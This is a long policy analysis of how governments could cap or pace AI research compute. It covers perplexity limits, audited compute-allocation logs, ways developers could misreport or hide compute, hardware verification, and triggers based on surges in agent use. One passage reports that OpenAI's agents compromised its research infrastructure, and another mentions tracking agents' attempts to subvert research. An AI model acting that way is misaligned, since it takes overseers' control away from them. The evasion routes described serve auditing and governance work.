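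On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also thinks AI could start improving pre-training rapidly as early as 2027, faster than safety research could keep up. A limit on perplexity would apply regardless of how much of the research AI had done, so regulators would not need to classify agents' work.

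Perplexity has a serious weakness as a measure of research ability, because it reflects pre-training and misses much of what developers add afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges that teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without reducing its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of the progress that turned chatbots into research agents.

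Companies would also need a common test. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its log-perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total log-perplexity of 200. If one model divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 350, their scores per token are 0.80 and 0.57. Dividing by characters instead would give both 0.20, but it would not correct for differences in training data, since one company's data might resemble the test passage more closely than another's.

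Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute, and would block the training or deployment of models that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. He did not specify the thresholds either, and would leave that to a qualified agency. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, object that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. They fear that judging models case by case would let companies continue dangerous work with official approval, Common Dreams reports. This objection applies less to a lag, because its length does not depend on anyone's assessment of the model.

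## Checking how compute is used

A deployment lag requires someone outside the company to know which models its chips are running, though no one has to judge how dangerous a model is. Only the developer knows this now. Verified compute allocation disclosures, the audited reports that Dean and Larsen propose, would give outsiders much of this information. The developer would log every job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check the result.

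### From job logs to a published summary

The log records all the compute a company uses, in chip-hours. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) likewise recommends counting everything a project uses, and notes that there is no standard method yet for deciding which activities count.

Each log entry lists the type of chip, the chip-hours and when the job ran. If the job ran a model for a customer or an employee, the entry also lists the model, the account, the number of tokens and whether the output will be used for training. If the job was an experiment, the entry lists its owner, code and datasets. One agent can start a hundred jobs, some of which start further agents, so each R&D entry also identifies the agent that launched the job and everything the job launched in turn. This lets an auditor trace a chain of automated experiments back to its beginning.

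The company then converts its chips to one unit. A developer with 310,000 H100s and 300,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips would have a million H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's ratio of 2.3 H100s to one TPUv7. If its research used 87,000 of the TPUs and no other chips, research would take up 20 per cent of the fleet at that ratio but 19 per cent at a ratio of 2.0. A developer could make its research share look slightly smaller by using whichever chip the conversion undervalues, so Dean and Larsen want the ratios published.

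Next, employees and AI models together classify each job as capabilities work or not. The company also estimates how many chips were idle, including spares, broken machines and new racks not yet in use. It might publish its totals every two weeks. Each report would also explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, estimate the error, and describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

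Thirty draws are enough to catch large deceptions. If a tenth of the compute labelled as non-capabilities research is really capabilities work, the chance that all 30 draws miss it is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. If only a hundredth is mislabelled, the chance rises to 74 per cent, though drawing a new sample every fortnight would soon lower it. Sampling only helps if the reader can recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

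### A cross-check on an imaginary fleet

The auditor can also start from the developer's total compute and work backwards. Suppose the developer with a million H100-equivalents claims that half of them served customers. The auditor counts the tokens that customers received, measures how much chip time each token takes, and finds that serving customers needed 10 per cent less compute than the developer claimed. The figures below are in thousands of H100-equivalents, averaged over two weeks.

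| Use | Developer's log | Confirmed by the auditor | Most that could be capabilities R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serving customers | 500 | 450 | 550 |
| Misuse classifiers | 100 | 100 | 450 |
| Idle | 100 | 100 | 350 |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 100 | 100 | 250 |
| Capabilities R&D | 200 | Not measured directly | 250 |

By subtracting only customer use, the auditor can conclude that R&D of all kinds took at most 55 per cent of the fleet, however the developer labelled its jobs. Each further use that the auditor confirms lowers the upper bound on capabilities R&D. The final bound is 25 per cent, while the developer claimed 20 per cent. This gap of 50,000 chips doesn't prove cheating, since servers may run less efficiently at busy times than in the auditor's test. But under a 20 per cent cap, the developer would have to explain it.

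For this bound to be safe, the auditor has to use a low estimate of customer use, because an overestimate makes research use look smaller than it is. Published accounts err on the high side. Tom's Hardware could establish only that paying customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, which means everything else took at least 73 per cent but doesn't set a maximum. Anthropic's filing also lists four makes of chip but not how many of each it uses, so nobody can use it to convert the dollars into H100-equivalents.

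### Whether every limit needs these records

Lifland argues that nearly every limit less drastic than switching chips off depends on records of this kind. An auditor has to confirm that a company's declared chips are doing what it claims and that it has no undeclared ones. A developer that wants to break any of these limits can try to defeat either check. Under a deployment lag, it could pass off research by its newest model as customer service, run the model on undeclared chips, or have an outside company do the work and send back the results. Requiring a monitor for every agent does little if agents can also run on chips without monitors. Lifland has medium confidence in this argument.

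His point about hidden chips applies to every limit proposed so far. Even a common limit on perplexity would fail if a developer could train a better model at an undeclared site. But the point about allocation does not apply to the installed-compute cap, which only requires counting chips.

To check a deployment lag, the auditor does need the log, but percentages of total compute are far too coarse. Ten thousand research agents, each processing ten million tokens a day, might use only about 0.05 per cent of the FLOP that OpenAI's fleet could perform at the end of 2025. An audit accurate to within 1 per cent of total compute could miss about 200,000 such agents. That error would hardly matter under a share cap, but it could make a lag meaningless. Enforcing a lag therefore also requires a measure such as strict control over who can load the new model.

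*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on agreements between hostile states, raises a similar objection to relying on totals. It argues that the split between training and inference reveals little about covert development, and that inspectors need records of individual jobs, which nobody should be able to replace later. Lifland's proposal partly meets this objection, because its totals come from a log of individual jobs and he considers publication less essential than the audit. Nearly every limit therefore needs the chip count and usually the log, while the published shares matter mainly for share caps.

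### Where capabilities research begins

An auditor who trusts every entry in the log may still disagree with the company about what a job was for. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities. The clearest cases are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support this work. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can get large capability gains from compute that isn't counted. But their definition would cover most research on AI models, including a good deal that a test based on large gains would allow.

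An auditor should classify each evaluation run by what the company does with the results rather than by the test's name. A team that tests a finished model for knowledge of biological weapons is measuring danger, so its work should fall outside the cap. If the company runs a mathematics test on twenty half-trained models to choose the best training method, the test is part of capabilities research. The same coding problems can be used for a safety test one week and for reinforcement learning the next.

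Interpretability research is harder to classify because its results are unpredictable. Researchers study a model's internal calculations, for example to find signs of deception, but they may also discover why the model fails at long proofs, which would help whoever trains the next one. Counting all interpretability as capabilities work would restrict some of the most useful safety research. A fairer rule would exempt it from the cap but count any follow-up work once a capabilities team starts using the findings. The compute spent on the original discovery would not count, but a company could hardly plan its research around accidental discoveries.

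Compute used for efficiency work should often count toward the cap, even when the work has a commercial purpose. Engineers who halve the chip time needed per token may only want to serve customers more cheaply, but the same chips can then run twice as many research agents. An exemption would make sense only for improvements that don't carry over to the models the company uses internally, and there are probably few of those.

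Customer data creates a timing problem. Dean and Larsen move a customer's conversation into the capabilities total if the developer trains on it, even after paraphrasing. But a company might decide to train on a conversation months after it published the report for the two weeks in which the conversation took place. It would then have to correct the old report, or decide when it logs each conversation whether it will train on it. The outright ban on such training in the AI Futures Project's August proposal would be much easier to audit.

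In the same proposal, the group said that regulators would find it very difficult to separate safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more than their regulators and most research mixes the two. It suggested requiring companies to publish their safety work and having auditors estimate how much a company would gain by building a project's discoveries into its leading models. With such estimates, a mixed project could count partly towards a cap, instead of entirely or not at all. Making them would require auditors who understand the research about as well as the people doing it.

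### Misreporting and the size of the error

Each way of misreporting compute leaves traces in some record other than the log.

| Kind of misreporting | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| Leaving chips out of the log | Purchase, rental and power records |
| Logging research as customer service | Token counts and customers' payments |
| Splitting a large job into small ones | Patterns across jobs, including the cloud company's own records |
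| Having outsiders do the research | Spending on contractors and on other companies' models |
| Concealing that customer data went into training | Records of where training data came from |
| Describing capabilities work as something else | The auditor's own reading of sampled projects |
| Overstating idle time | Power readings |

Cloud companies can provide useful evidence of how compute is used, because developers that rent their chips cannot edit the companies' records. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist write that a method based on what cloud providers can realistically observe would probably catch developers that split up jobs to avoid regulation.

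Dean and Larsen worry particularly about research done by outsiders and about generous classification, since neither requires anyone to lie. A team that needs chips will tend to describe its project in whatever way gets them. They want each report to state explicitly that neither is happening, and they want companies to publish the reports where false statements carry a penalty. The reports could start as part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later move into financial disclosures. Executives liable for the figures would then have their own reasons to investigate their staff.

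Even so, Dean and Larsen consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would put companies under great pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent despite that pressure. They base this figure on their own reasoning about possible attacks and defences, not on a trial, and no developer has yet published an audited disclosure that could confirm it.

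If the error is 6 per cent of total compute, a developer under a 20 per cent cap could be using 26 per cent. If its fleet triples every year, its R&D compute would then be about 10 months behind an uncapped developer's instead of 13, so the cap would keep most of its effect. The same error matters much more under a tight cap. If the regulator held research compute constant by lowering the cap to 6.7 and then 2.2 per cent, an error of 6 points would almost double the first allowance and nearly quadruple the second. A regulator planning to tighten a cap would therefore need either better audits each year or an absolute limit on chips instead.

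### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Outsiders already work inside one leading developer. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, with limited redactions for matters such as customer data and some details of model architecture. CNA does not list compute among the redactions, but Anthropic gives it as an example of information too commercially sensitive to make public, so it is unclear whether METR could publish a breakdown of chip use.

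People with this access can read internal records, question staff and notice when the answers don't match the records. METR's separate eleven-week study of how fast Anthropic is developing its models gives some idea of the benefit. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. Readers could not have established this from the public report alone.

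METR's access did not remove all doubt. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no major shortage of compute, data or new algorithms ahead over the next twelve months, but changed its view of these obstacles several times during the study. Anthropic redacted some material, but METR had secured the right to disclose when a finding depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss. Auditors of compute would need at least the same right to disclose when their findings depend on redacted material.

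Independence is a further problem. Anthropic's own criteria are that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its work, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Developers also grant all this access voluntarily, so they could withdraw it when an audit became inconvenient.

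Whistleblowers can reveal information that outsiders invited in by a company may never see. The AI Futures Project thinks that staff interviews, legal protection for whistleblowers and harsh penalties for companies might be enough to verify how much compute serves customers. Large-scale deception would be hard to keep secret because many engineers would have to schedule the jobs and use the results. A small group running a few hundred agents would be harder to expose because fewer employees would know about it.

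### Checks built into chips and data centres

Hardware can provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Many modern processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can produce a signed statement of what software is running. The start-up Lucid Computing is building software for this area that would report whether a chip is running a particular model or training one, and would reveal nothing else. The company Amodo Design repeats parts of a job elsewhere and compares the outputs, which would show whether a data centre really ran the approved model. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes both projects and notes that neither can detect training at a hidden site and that both need the inspected company to cooperate.

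Part of this technology is close to ordinary commercial use. In August, OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, announced an open standard for hardware-backed records of which software ran, under which policies and with which tools. The announcement is a vendor's account of its own product, and it concerns businesses that want to supervise their AI agents. If an AI developer's computers kept such records, they could confirm that a job ran last January's model rather than October's, which would help check compliance with a deployment lag. They could not show whether the person using the model was a customer or a contractor doing research for the developer.

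Network taps, devices that observe the traffic between chips, could help distinguish large training runs from inference. They would be less useful for distinguishing research agents from customers' agents, because both produce similar traffic.

Opinions differ on how ready these tools are. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what inspectors can verify now or soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others need major investment in new equipment. Free Times reported in June 2026 that the US government considered the tools too immature for a treaty. The disagreement is partly about who might cheat. The AI Futures Project expects embedded auditors to be enough for American companies, which are unlikely to tamper with their own chips.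 For an agreement with China, it wants network taps and other hardware, because a government could interfere with the machines or their supply. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour developing verification technology now, because this would be worthwhile even if automated research proved harmless.

### Trade secrets and private conversations

A good audit exposes a lot about a company's research. A log that names the code, data and chips behind every experiment is close to a guide to that work, and a rival could learn from a summary alone that the company had doubled its spending on data generation. Dean and Larsen's published categories are broad enough to hide most of this, but the descriptions of sampled projects reveal more. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists trade secrets among the legal risks for companies that agree to slow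 down together, along with the more serious risk that a court finds the agreement illegally restricts competition.

Checking how compute is used can also expose customers' private data. Some customers have contracts that forbid a developer to keep their conversations, so the proposed log lists their account and the number of tokens they used, but includes no transcript. An auditor can then check that someone paid for the service, but not whether the customer was producing training data for the developer. Inspecting the data that enters training is a better way to detect this than reading private conversations. Network taps pose a larger privacy risk, because a careless design would let inspectors see everyone's traffic.

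Technical methods can reduce the exposure. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes work at OpenMined on audits in which the developer never hands its model to the auditor. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI auditors, since a company can shut one down and erase its memory after it has answered the agreed questions. But a developer might be tempted to supply its own model as the auditor, and that model would then be judging research that may include work by other copies of it.

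*Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, doubts that better tools will resolve the conflict between verification and secrecy, because analysis that detects more violations also uncovers more secrets. It cites the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept to keep inspectors out, rather than a calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

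## Surges in internal compute use as a warning sign

Records good enough to enforce a limit could also help a government decide when to impose one. If a developer's agents suddenly used far more compute, AI might be starting to speed up its own development. But the increase might also come from researchers using a better coding tool, or from agents wasting compute.

To tell these apart, an observer has to separate three quantities. The amount of work that agents do, in tokens or agent-hours, is the easiest to count. The share of R&D compute that runs the agents also depends on how much chip time each token takes and how fast the fleet grows. The third quantity, research progress, is the one that matters, and it can stay the same while the other two rise. If a laboratory doubled its agents' tokens while halving the chip time per token, the agents' share of compute would not change, and an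 observer could not tell from either number whether the agents had discovered anything.

### Agent use at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's September report has the most detailed figures. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including project managers and people who build infrastructure. Its data cover most but not all coding-agent use.

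The agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. That is about 25 agent-hours per human workday, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. The ratio measures only running time, so an hour in which an agent makes no progress counts the same as an hour in which it fixes a bug.

The dollar figures use OpenAI's standard retail rates, as the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua points out. They show what a customer would pay for the same tokens, not what the tokens cost OpenAI. If the chip time cost a third of the list price, for example, $600 of use would cost OpenAI $200.

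The investor Tomasz Tunguz puts the median at $14 a day in late March, which implies a 43-fold rise in under five months, or a doubling about every 26 days. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* similarly reported that the value of researchers' agent use had recently been doubling roughly every month. Epoch used breakpoint fits, which let the growth rate change partway through the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes a version of this method for benchmark scores. That version compares a single straight line with two joined lines and accepts the break only if the better fit outweighs a penalty for the extra complexity.

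Growth was uneven, so a monthly doubling is only an average. On OpenAI's chart, as Willison (2026) describes it, the median stayed at about $150 to $165 from June into July, then climbed steeply to roughly $600 by late August.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* counts output tokens instead of dollars. Median use in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. But use also rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. Neither of those departments trains models, so much of the rise among researchers probably came from a company-wide switch from chatbots to agents.

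Anthropic publishes a count of its agents, and Mint reports that in August about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. This count can't be converted into a share of compute without knowing how much each agent uses. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, or about $109 million a day. Each agent would cost about $36 a day if the 30,000 used 1 per cent of that, or about $360 if they used 10 per cent. Either figure is plausible for an agent that runs around the clock.

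OpenAI's two percentiles allow a rough estimate of the agents' share of R&D compute. The top tenth of researchers each used at least $7,000 a day and the next four tenths at least $600, so the mean was at least $940 (0.1 × 7,000 + 0.4 × 600), or $940,000 a day for every thousand researchers. If OpenAI's compute spending triples in 2026 and half of it goes to R&D, as in 2025, R&D compute will cost about $67 million a day, and agents will account for about 1.4 per cent of that for every thousand researchers. The real share could be several times higher or lower, because list prices probably overstate OpenAI's costs, while the heaviest users may raise the mean well above $940.

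Coding agents' share of research compute may be small, but OpenAI said in July that it had grown a hundredfold in six months, which implies a doubling about every 27 days.

Research itself has sped up far less. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's later estimate was higher, but still only about twice the earlier pace. If OpenAI's experience was similar, its pace of research perhaps doubled while its researchers' use of agents grew about 40-fold.

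### False alarms

Willison's best guess is that the jump in late July came when OpenAI's staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A new model can raise spending because people trust it with more work, it writes more tokens for the same task, or each token costs more. This case is the hardest to judge because a better model may also speed up research, in which case the surge is not a false alarm.

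When compute use is measured in dollars, a price change can look like a change in use. A researcher whose agents use 100 million tokens a day at $6 per million uses $600 of compute a day. If the next model costs $12 per million, that figure doubles even if the agents use no more tokens. A price cut could hide a real increase. Reporting chip-hours instead of dollars avoids both errors.

Wasteful agents can also inflate the total. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes an OpenAI engineer's bill of $1.3 million a month, or about $43,000 a day. That equals the use of about 70 median researchers. Using the median limits the effect of such outliers, but it would miss a small team running a large automated research programme. A regulator would therefore need both the median and the total.

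The agents' share can rise even if they do no extra work, because other research has shrunk. A pause in training, such as OpenAI's pause that summer, would have this effect.

### Missed alarms

A regulator that tracks only the agents' share of compute would miss increases in their number that come from better hardware and software. Epoch AI found in November that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. The same amount of rated compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agentic work. If models also became four times as efficient over the year, as Forethought's six-month doubling time implies, a constant share of a fleet with constant rated compute could support about seven times as many agents. The true figure would be lower if the two estimates partly count the same improvements.

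A developer could also move the work to contractors or log it under product engineering, and only audits like those described earlier would catch this. Token counts can also fall for innocent reasons, such as cost control. Microsoft is imposing token limits after one employee spent $28,000 on AI in a month, according to dev.ua. Such limits might cut waste without reducing useful research.

A subtler problem is that the most important change may use very little compute. Chan and colleagues warn that agents could automate nearly all of AI research while one human task, such as setting the research direction, still limited the overall pace. Automating that task could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. High-level planning still makes up very little of the output of OpenAI's agents, so if agents took it over, total compute use might hardly change.

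### Measures that could tell them apart

Three further measures would help to interpret a surge. The number of experiments per researcher shows whether the agents' work leads to more tests. Agents' success rate without human help shows whether they are becoming more capable or just doing more work. Algorithmic efficiency shows whether the research is producing better methods. The table gives the expected pattern for each cause.

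| Cause | Agent use | Experiments per researcher | Success without help | Algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | Up, in dollars only | Flat | Flat | Usual pace |
| Wasteful agents | Up | Flat, or more trivial tests | Flat | Usual pace |
| New model with little effect on research | Up | Slightly up | Up | Usual pace |
| Real acceleration | Up | Up | Up | Faster |
| Real acceleration with more efficient or relabelled agents | Flat | Up | Up | Faster |

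OpenAI already tracks how many experiments each active experimenter runs. In August the number was the highest since records began in January 2025, and it had risen along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly. If experiments per researcher and experiment compute per researcher both double, the extra chips could explain the whole increase. A regulator would therefore need both numbers and the size of the experiments, because agents can easily launch thousands of tiny tests.

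OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, and success rates generally rose in several groups between January and July. The grouping matters because researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which could otherwise hide the progress.

Human interventions are harder to interpret. They may become rarer because agents need less help, or because people have stopped checking. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that the intervention rate doesn't show whether staff understand the code or just ask for another attempt when something fails. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

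Algorithmic efficiency comes closest to measuring progress directly. Chan and colleagues define improvement in it as the yearly reduction in compute needed to reach a given score. But a developer may have to train extra models to measure it, and larger training runs can make research look more productive than it is. In one comparison they cite, transformers, the design behind current language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer would therefore appear to have made a fourfold gain just by moving to the larger scale.

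Efficiency measurements are also slow to give a clear signal. Efficiency improves by 12 per cent a month if it doubles every six months, and by 26 per cent a month if it doubles every three. An error of 10 percentage points in a single month's measurement could hide most of that difference.

Some newer measures compare what agents use with what they achieve. METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents, counting the costs of tokens, experiments and labour. Wasteful spending would raise the token count but not the horizon. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates how long a person's tasks would take without AI and divides that by the time the person spent on them with AI. It counts each ten-minute window of human activity once, however many sessions are open,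 so running four agents at once doesn't automatically look like a fourfold gain.

Epoch AI applied a related method to 7,524 changes in OpenAI's public Codex repository. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing fraction of days, a contributor's output would have taken more than 24 hours of unaided work. This is evidence of faster coding, but the code was for a product rather than for research into new models.

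Outsiders without internal data have weaker clues. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looks at benchmark results, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of compute, which should rise if algorithms improve rapidly relative to the supply of chips. Strong customer demand would also raise that price. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only direct evidence from inside the companies can show how much AI speeds up its own development.

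### Designing a trigger

California's law already requires confidential summaries of internal-use risks about every three months, so a regulator might ask for compute figures on the same schedule. Suppose agents use 2 per cent of a developer's R&D compute at the time of the first report, and their share doubles every month. The second report would show 16 per cent. If the growth continued, the share would pass 50 per cent about seven weeks later, before the third report.

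Half of R&D compute is a reasonable danger level for this example because Cunningham and colleagues' older data suggest that progress could sustain its own acceleration at close to that share of the R&D budget. Better agents could lower the level. If the true level were 25 per cent, every trigger calculated below would halve.

The trigger has to be low enough to allow for growth that nobody has seen yet. In the worst case, the share is just below the trigger in one report, grows until the next, and keeps growing while officials decide what to do. The highest safe trigger is therefore

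trigger = danger level ÷ 2^((reporting interval + response time) ÷ doubling time)

With a danger level of 50 per cent and a response time of two weeks, the formula gives:

| Reporting interval | Share doubles every two weeks | Every month | Every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.4% | 4.4% | 22% |
| One month | 6% | 18% | 35% |
| Two weeks | 12.5% | 25% | 40% |
| One day | 24% | 35% | 44% |

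With quarterly reports and monthly doubling, the trigger would have to be 4.4 per cent. A leading developer may already exceed that, in which case the trigger would always be met. Monthly reports allow a more useful trigger of 18 per cent. The reporting interval should therefore be no longer than the shortest plausible doubling time, which on present trends means a month at most. The fortnightly disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would leave some margin in case growth is faster.

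Once reports arrive daily, most of the remaining delay comes from the response. Cutting the response time from two weeks to one day would raise the safe trigger from 35 to 48 per cent. People can't investigate a surge in a day, but software can hold the agents' share at its current level in the meantime.

A workable rule might combine these parts. The developer would meter its agents' chip-hours every day. If their share passed 18 per cent, the system would notify the regulator and hold the share there for two weeks. Reviewers would then check the companion measures and lift the hold if prices or waste explained the surge. If experiments and unaided success had both risen by more than extra compute could explain, the hold would continue until the developer had measured its algorithmic efficiency. The regulator could then impose a share cap or a deployment lag.

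This hold is mild enough that frequent false alarms would be acceptable. Without it, a share that doubles monthly would grow from 18 to about 25 per cent in two weeks, so the hold would temporarily deny agents at most 7 per cent of the developer's R&D compute, which the developer could use for experiments instead. A permanent cap based on the same signal would be hard to justify, because both waste and discovery can produce that signal.

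The rule needs a second trigger to catch warning signs that monitoring compute use would miss. A regulator could, for example, require a review whenever algorithmic efficiency doubled within three months, twice as fast as Forethought's estimate of the recent pace, even if the agents' share of compute hadn't changed. This trigger would react more slowly, but developers couldn't defeat it by relabelling agents. A developer might still hide its best methods when its efficiency was tested, so the regulator would want outside evaluators to run the tests.

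### Who would have to report

Both leading developers have asked for more disclosure. OpenAI argued in its September report that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic plans to publish its own measures regularly and suggests that other developers do the same, though it acknowledges that no standard methods exist and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. Anthropic must already have measured the compute behind its AI-driven research, because it has published the fraction of that compute devoted to safety. Reporting the agents' share of all R&D compute should be a small further step.

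Chan and colleagues offer the fullest list of what to report. Their 14 metrics include the distribution of compute across research activities and the capital share (compute spending as a percentage of all R&D spending). Automation should change both if agents replace paid staff, but a larger training run would also raise the capital share. They suggest comparing internal with external inference, so that a company's general growth isn't mistaken for automation. Other metrics cover how researchers spend their time, which actions agents may take without approval, and how often agents try to subvert research.

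They consider compute breakdowns highly sensitive, because rivals could use them to estimate a company's resources and productivity. They therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Confidential reporting would suit a trigger well, since only the regulator needs the figures immediately. But it would contribute less to the public debate that OpenAI says it wants.

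Chan and colleagues also warn that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, so there may be little time to act once they look alarming. CSET similarly concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, but it still supports better access to indicators.

None of this reporting includes a point at which a developer must act. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its metrics would trigger limits. They cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, some of whom doubted that anyone could define a useful red line. One argued that the more concrete a red line is, the "more decoupled" it becomes from the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion. The 18 per cent trigger has this weakness, since it is concrete but only loosely connected to that risk.

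Bodkin and colleagues propose testing human understanding instead. An independent auditor would pick an important experiment or change, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it and any release that depended on it would stop until they could. A team whose agents produced more than people could follow would eventually fail an audit, however efficient or well hidden the agents' compute use was. But a team could understand every step of dangerously fast research, so the audits would protect human oversight without necessarily limiting the pace.

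## How progress continues under a cap

A government cap on research compute would slow AI progress without stopping it. Developers could move chips to work that the cap didn't cover, or find algorithms that needed fewer chips. Discoveries they couldn't use under the cap would still be available when it ended. Developers not subject to the cap, especially those in China, would keep working. Some of these problems can be addressed in how the cap is written.

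### Moving chips to other models

The best evidence on substitution inside a company comes from OpenAI in the summer of 2026, although it was tightening security, not testing a cap. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran training software in isolated containers. It soon restored the service with stricter rules, but reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the other measures. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and put its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued. It also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume case by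 case.

On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, its next model, might have critical cyber capabilities, and required Astra to run in more secure environments. OpenAI reports that the GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent in the following week. The allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

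These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips beforehand. For every 100 chips at the start, the number used for Astra-class models would have dropped from 25.5 to 10.4, while the number used for other models rose from 74.5 to 87.3. The total fell by only about 2 per cent.

OpenAI calls this pattern consistent with substitution, and its researchers described finding other uses for chips they could no longer use for Astra. But the data cover only one week and could have other explanations. Some of the rise in chip use for other models may have been a recovery from the July shutdown. Most of the Astra experiments between 20 July and 6 August tested safety and security improvements, so the later fall in Astra's chip use didn't start from an ordinary level of capabilities research. The figures also cover only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, and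 they measure chip use rather than what researchers learned. Researchers might learn little about Astra from a week of training a weaker model, or nearly as much as they would from training Astra itself.

This is evidence about partial limits, because OpenAI restricted one class of model and left its researchers free to run anything else on the same chips, much as a deployment lag would. Under a cap on all R&D compute, a chip that moved from Astra to another model would still count towards the limit. A total cap of 85 chips for every 100 OpenAI was using would have forced it to cut its use by 15 per cent, whichever models it ran.

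A limit on one kind of training also covers less when developers shift compute to other kinds. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide their compute. Pre-training's share was 67 per cent in early 2024 and was projected to fall to 7 per cent by late 2026, while post-training's share was projected to rise from about 5 to 55 per cent. On these figures, a limit on pre-training would have covered most of the two companies' compute in early 2024 but would miss nearly all of it by late 2026.

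A cap on total compute still lets a developer choose which experiments to drop. If its managers could tell which were least promising, they would cancel those first, and research progress would fall by a smaller proportion than compute.

### More research from each chip

Even a cap on total compute limits only the number of chips, and better algorithms let the same chips run more agents and experiments. thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The employee therefore considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute alone.

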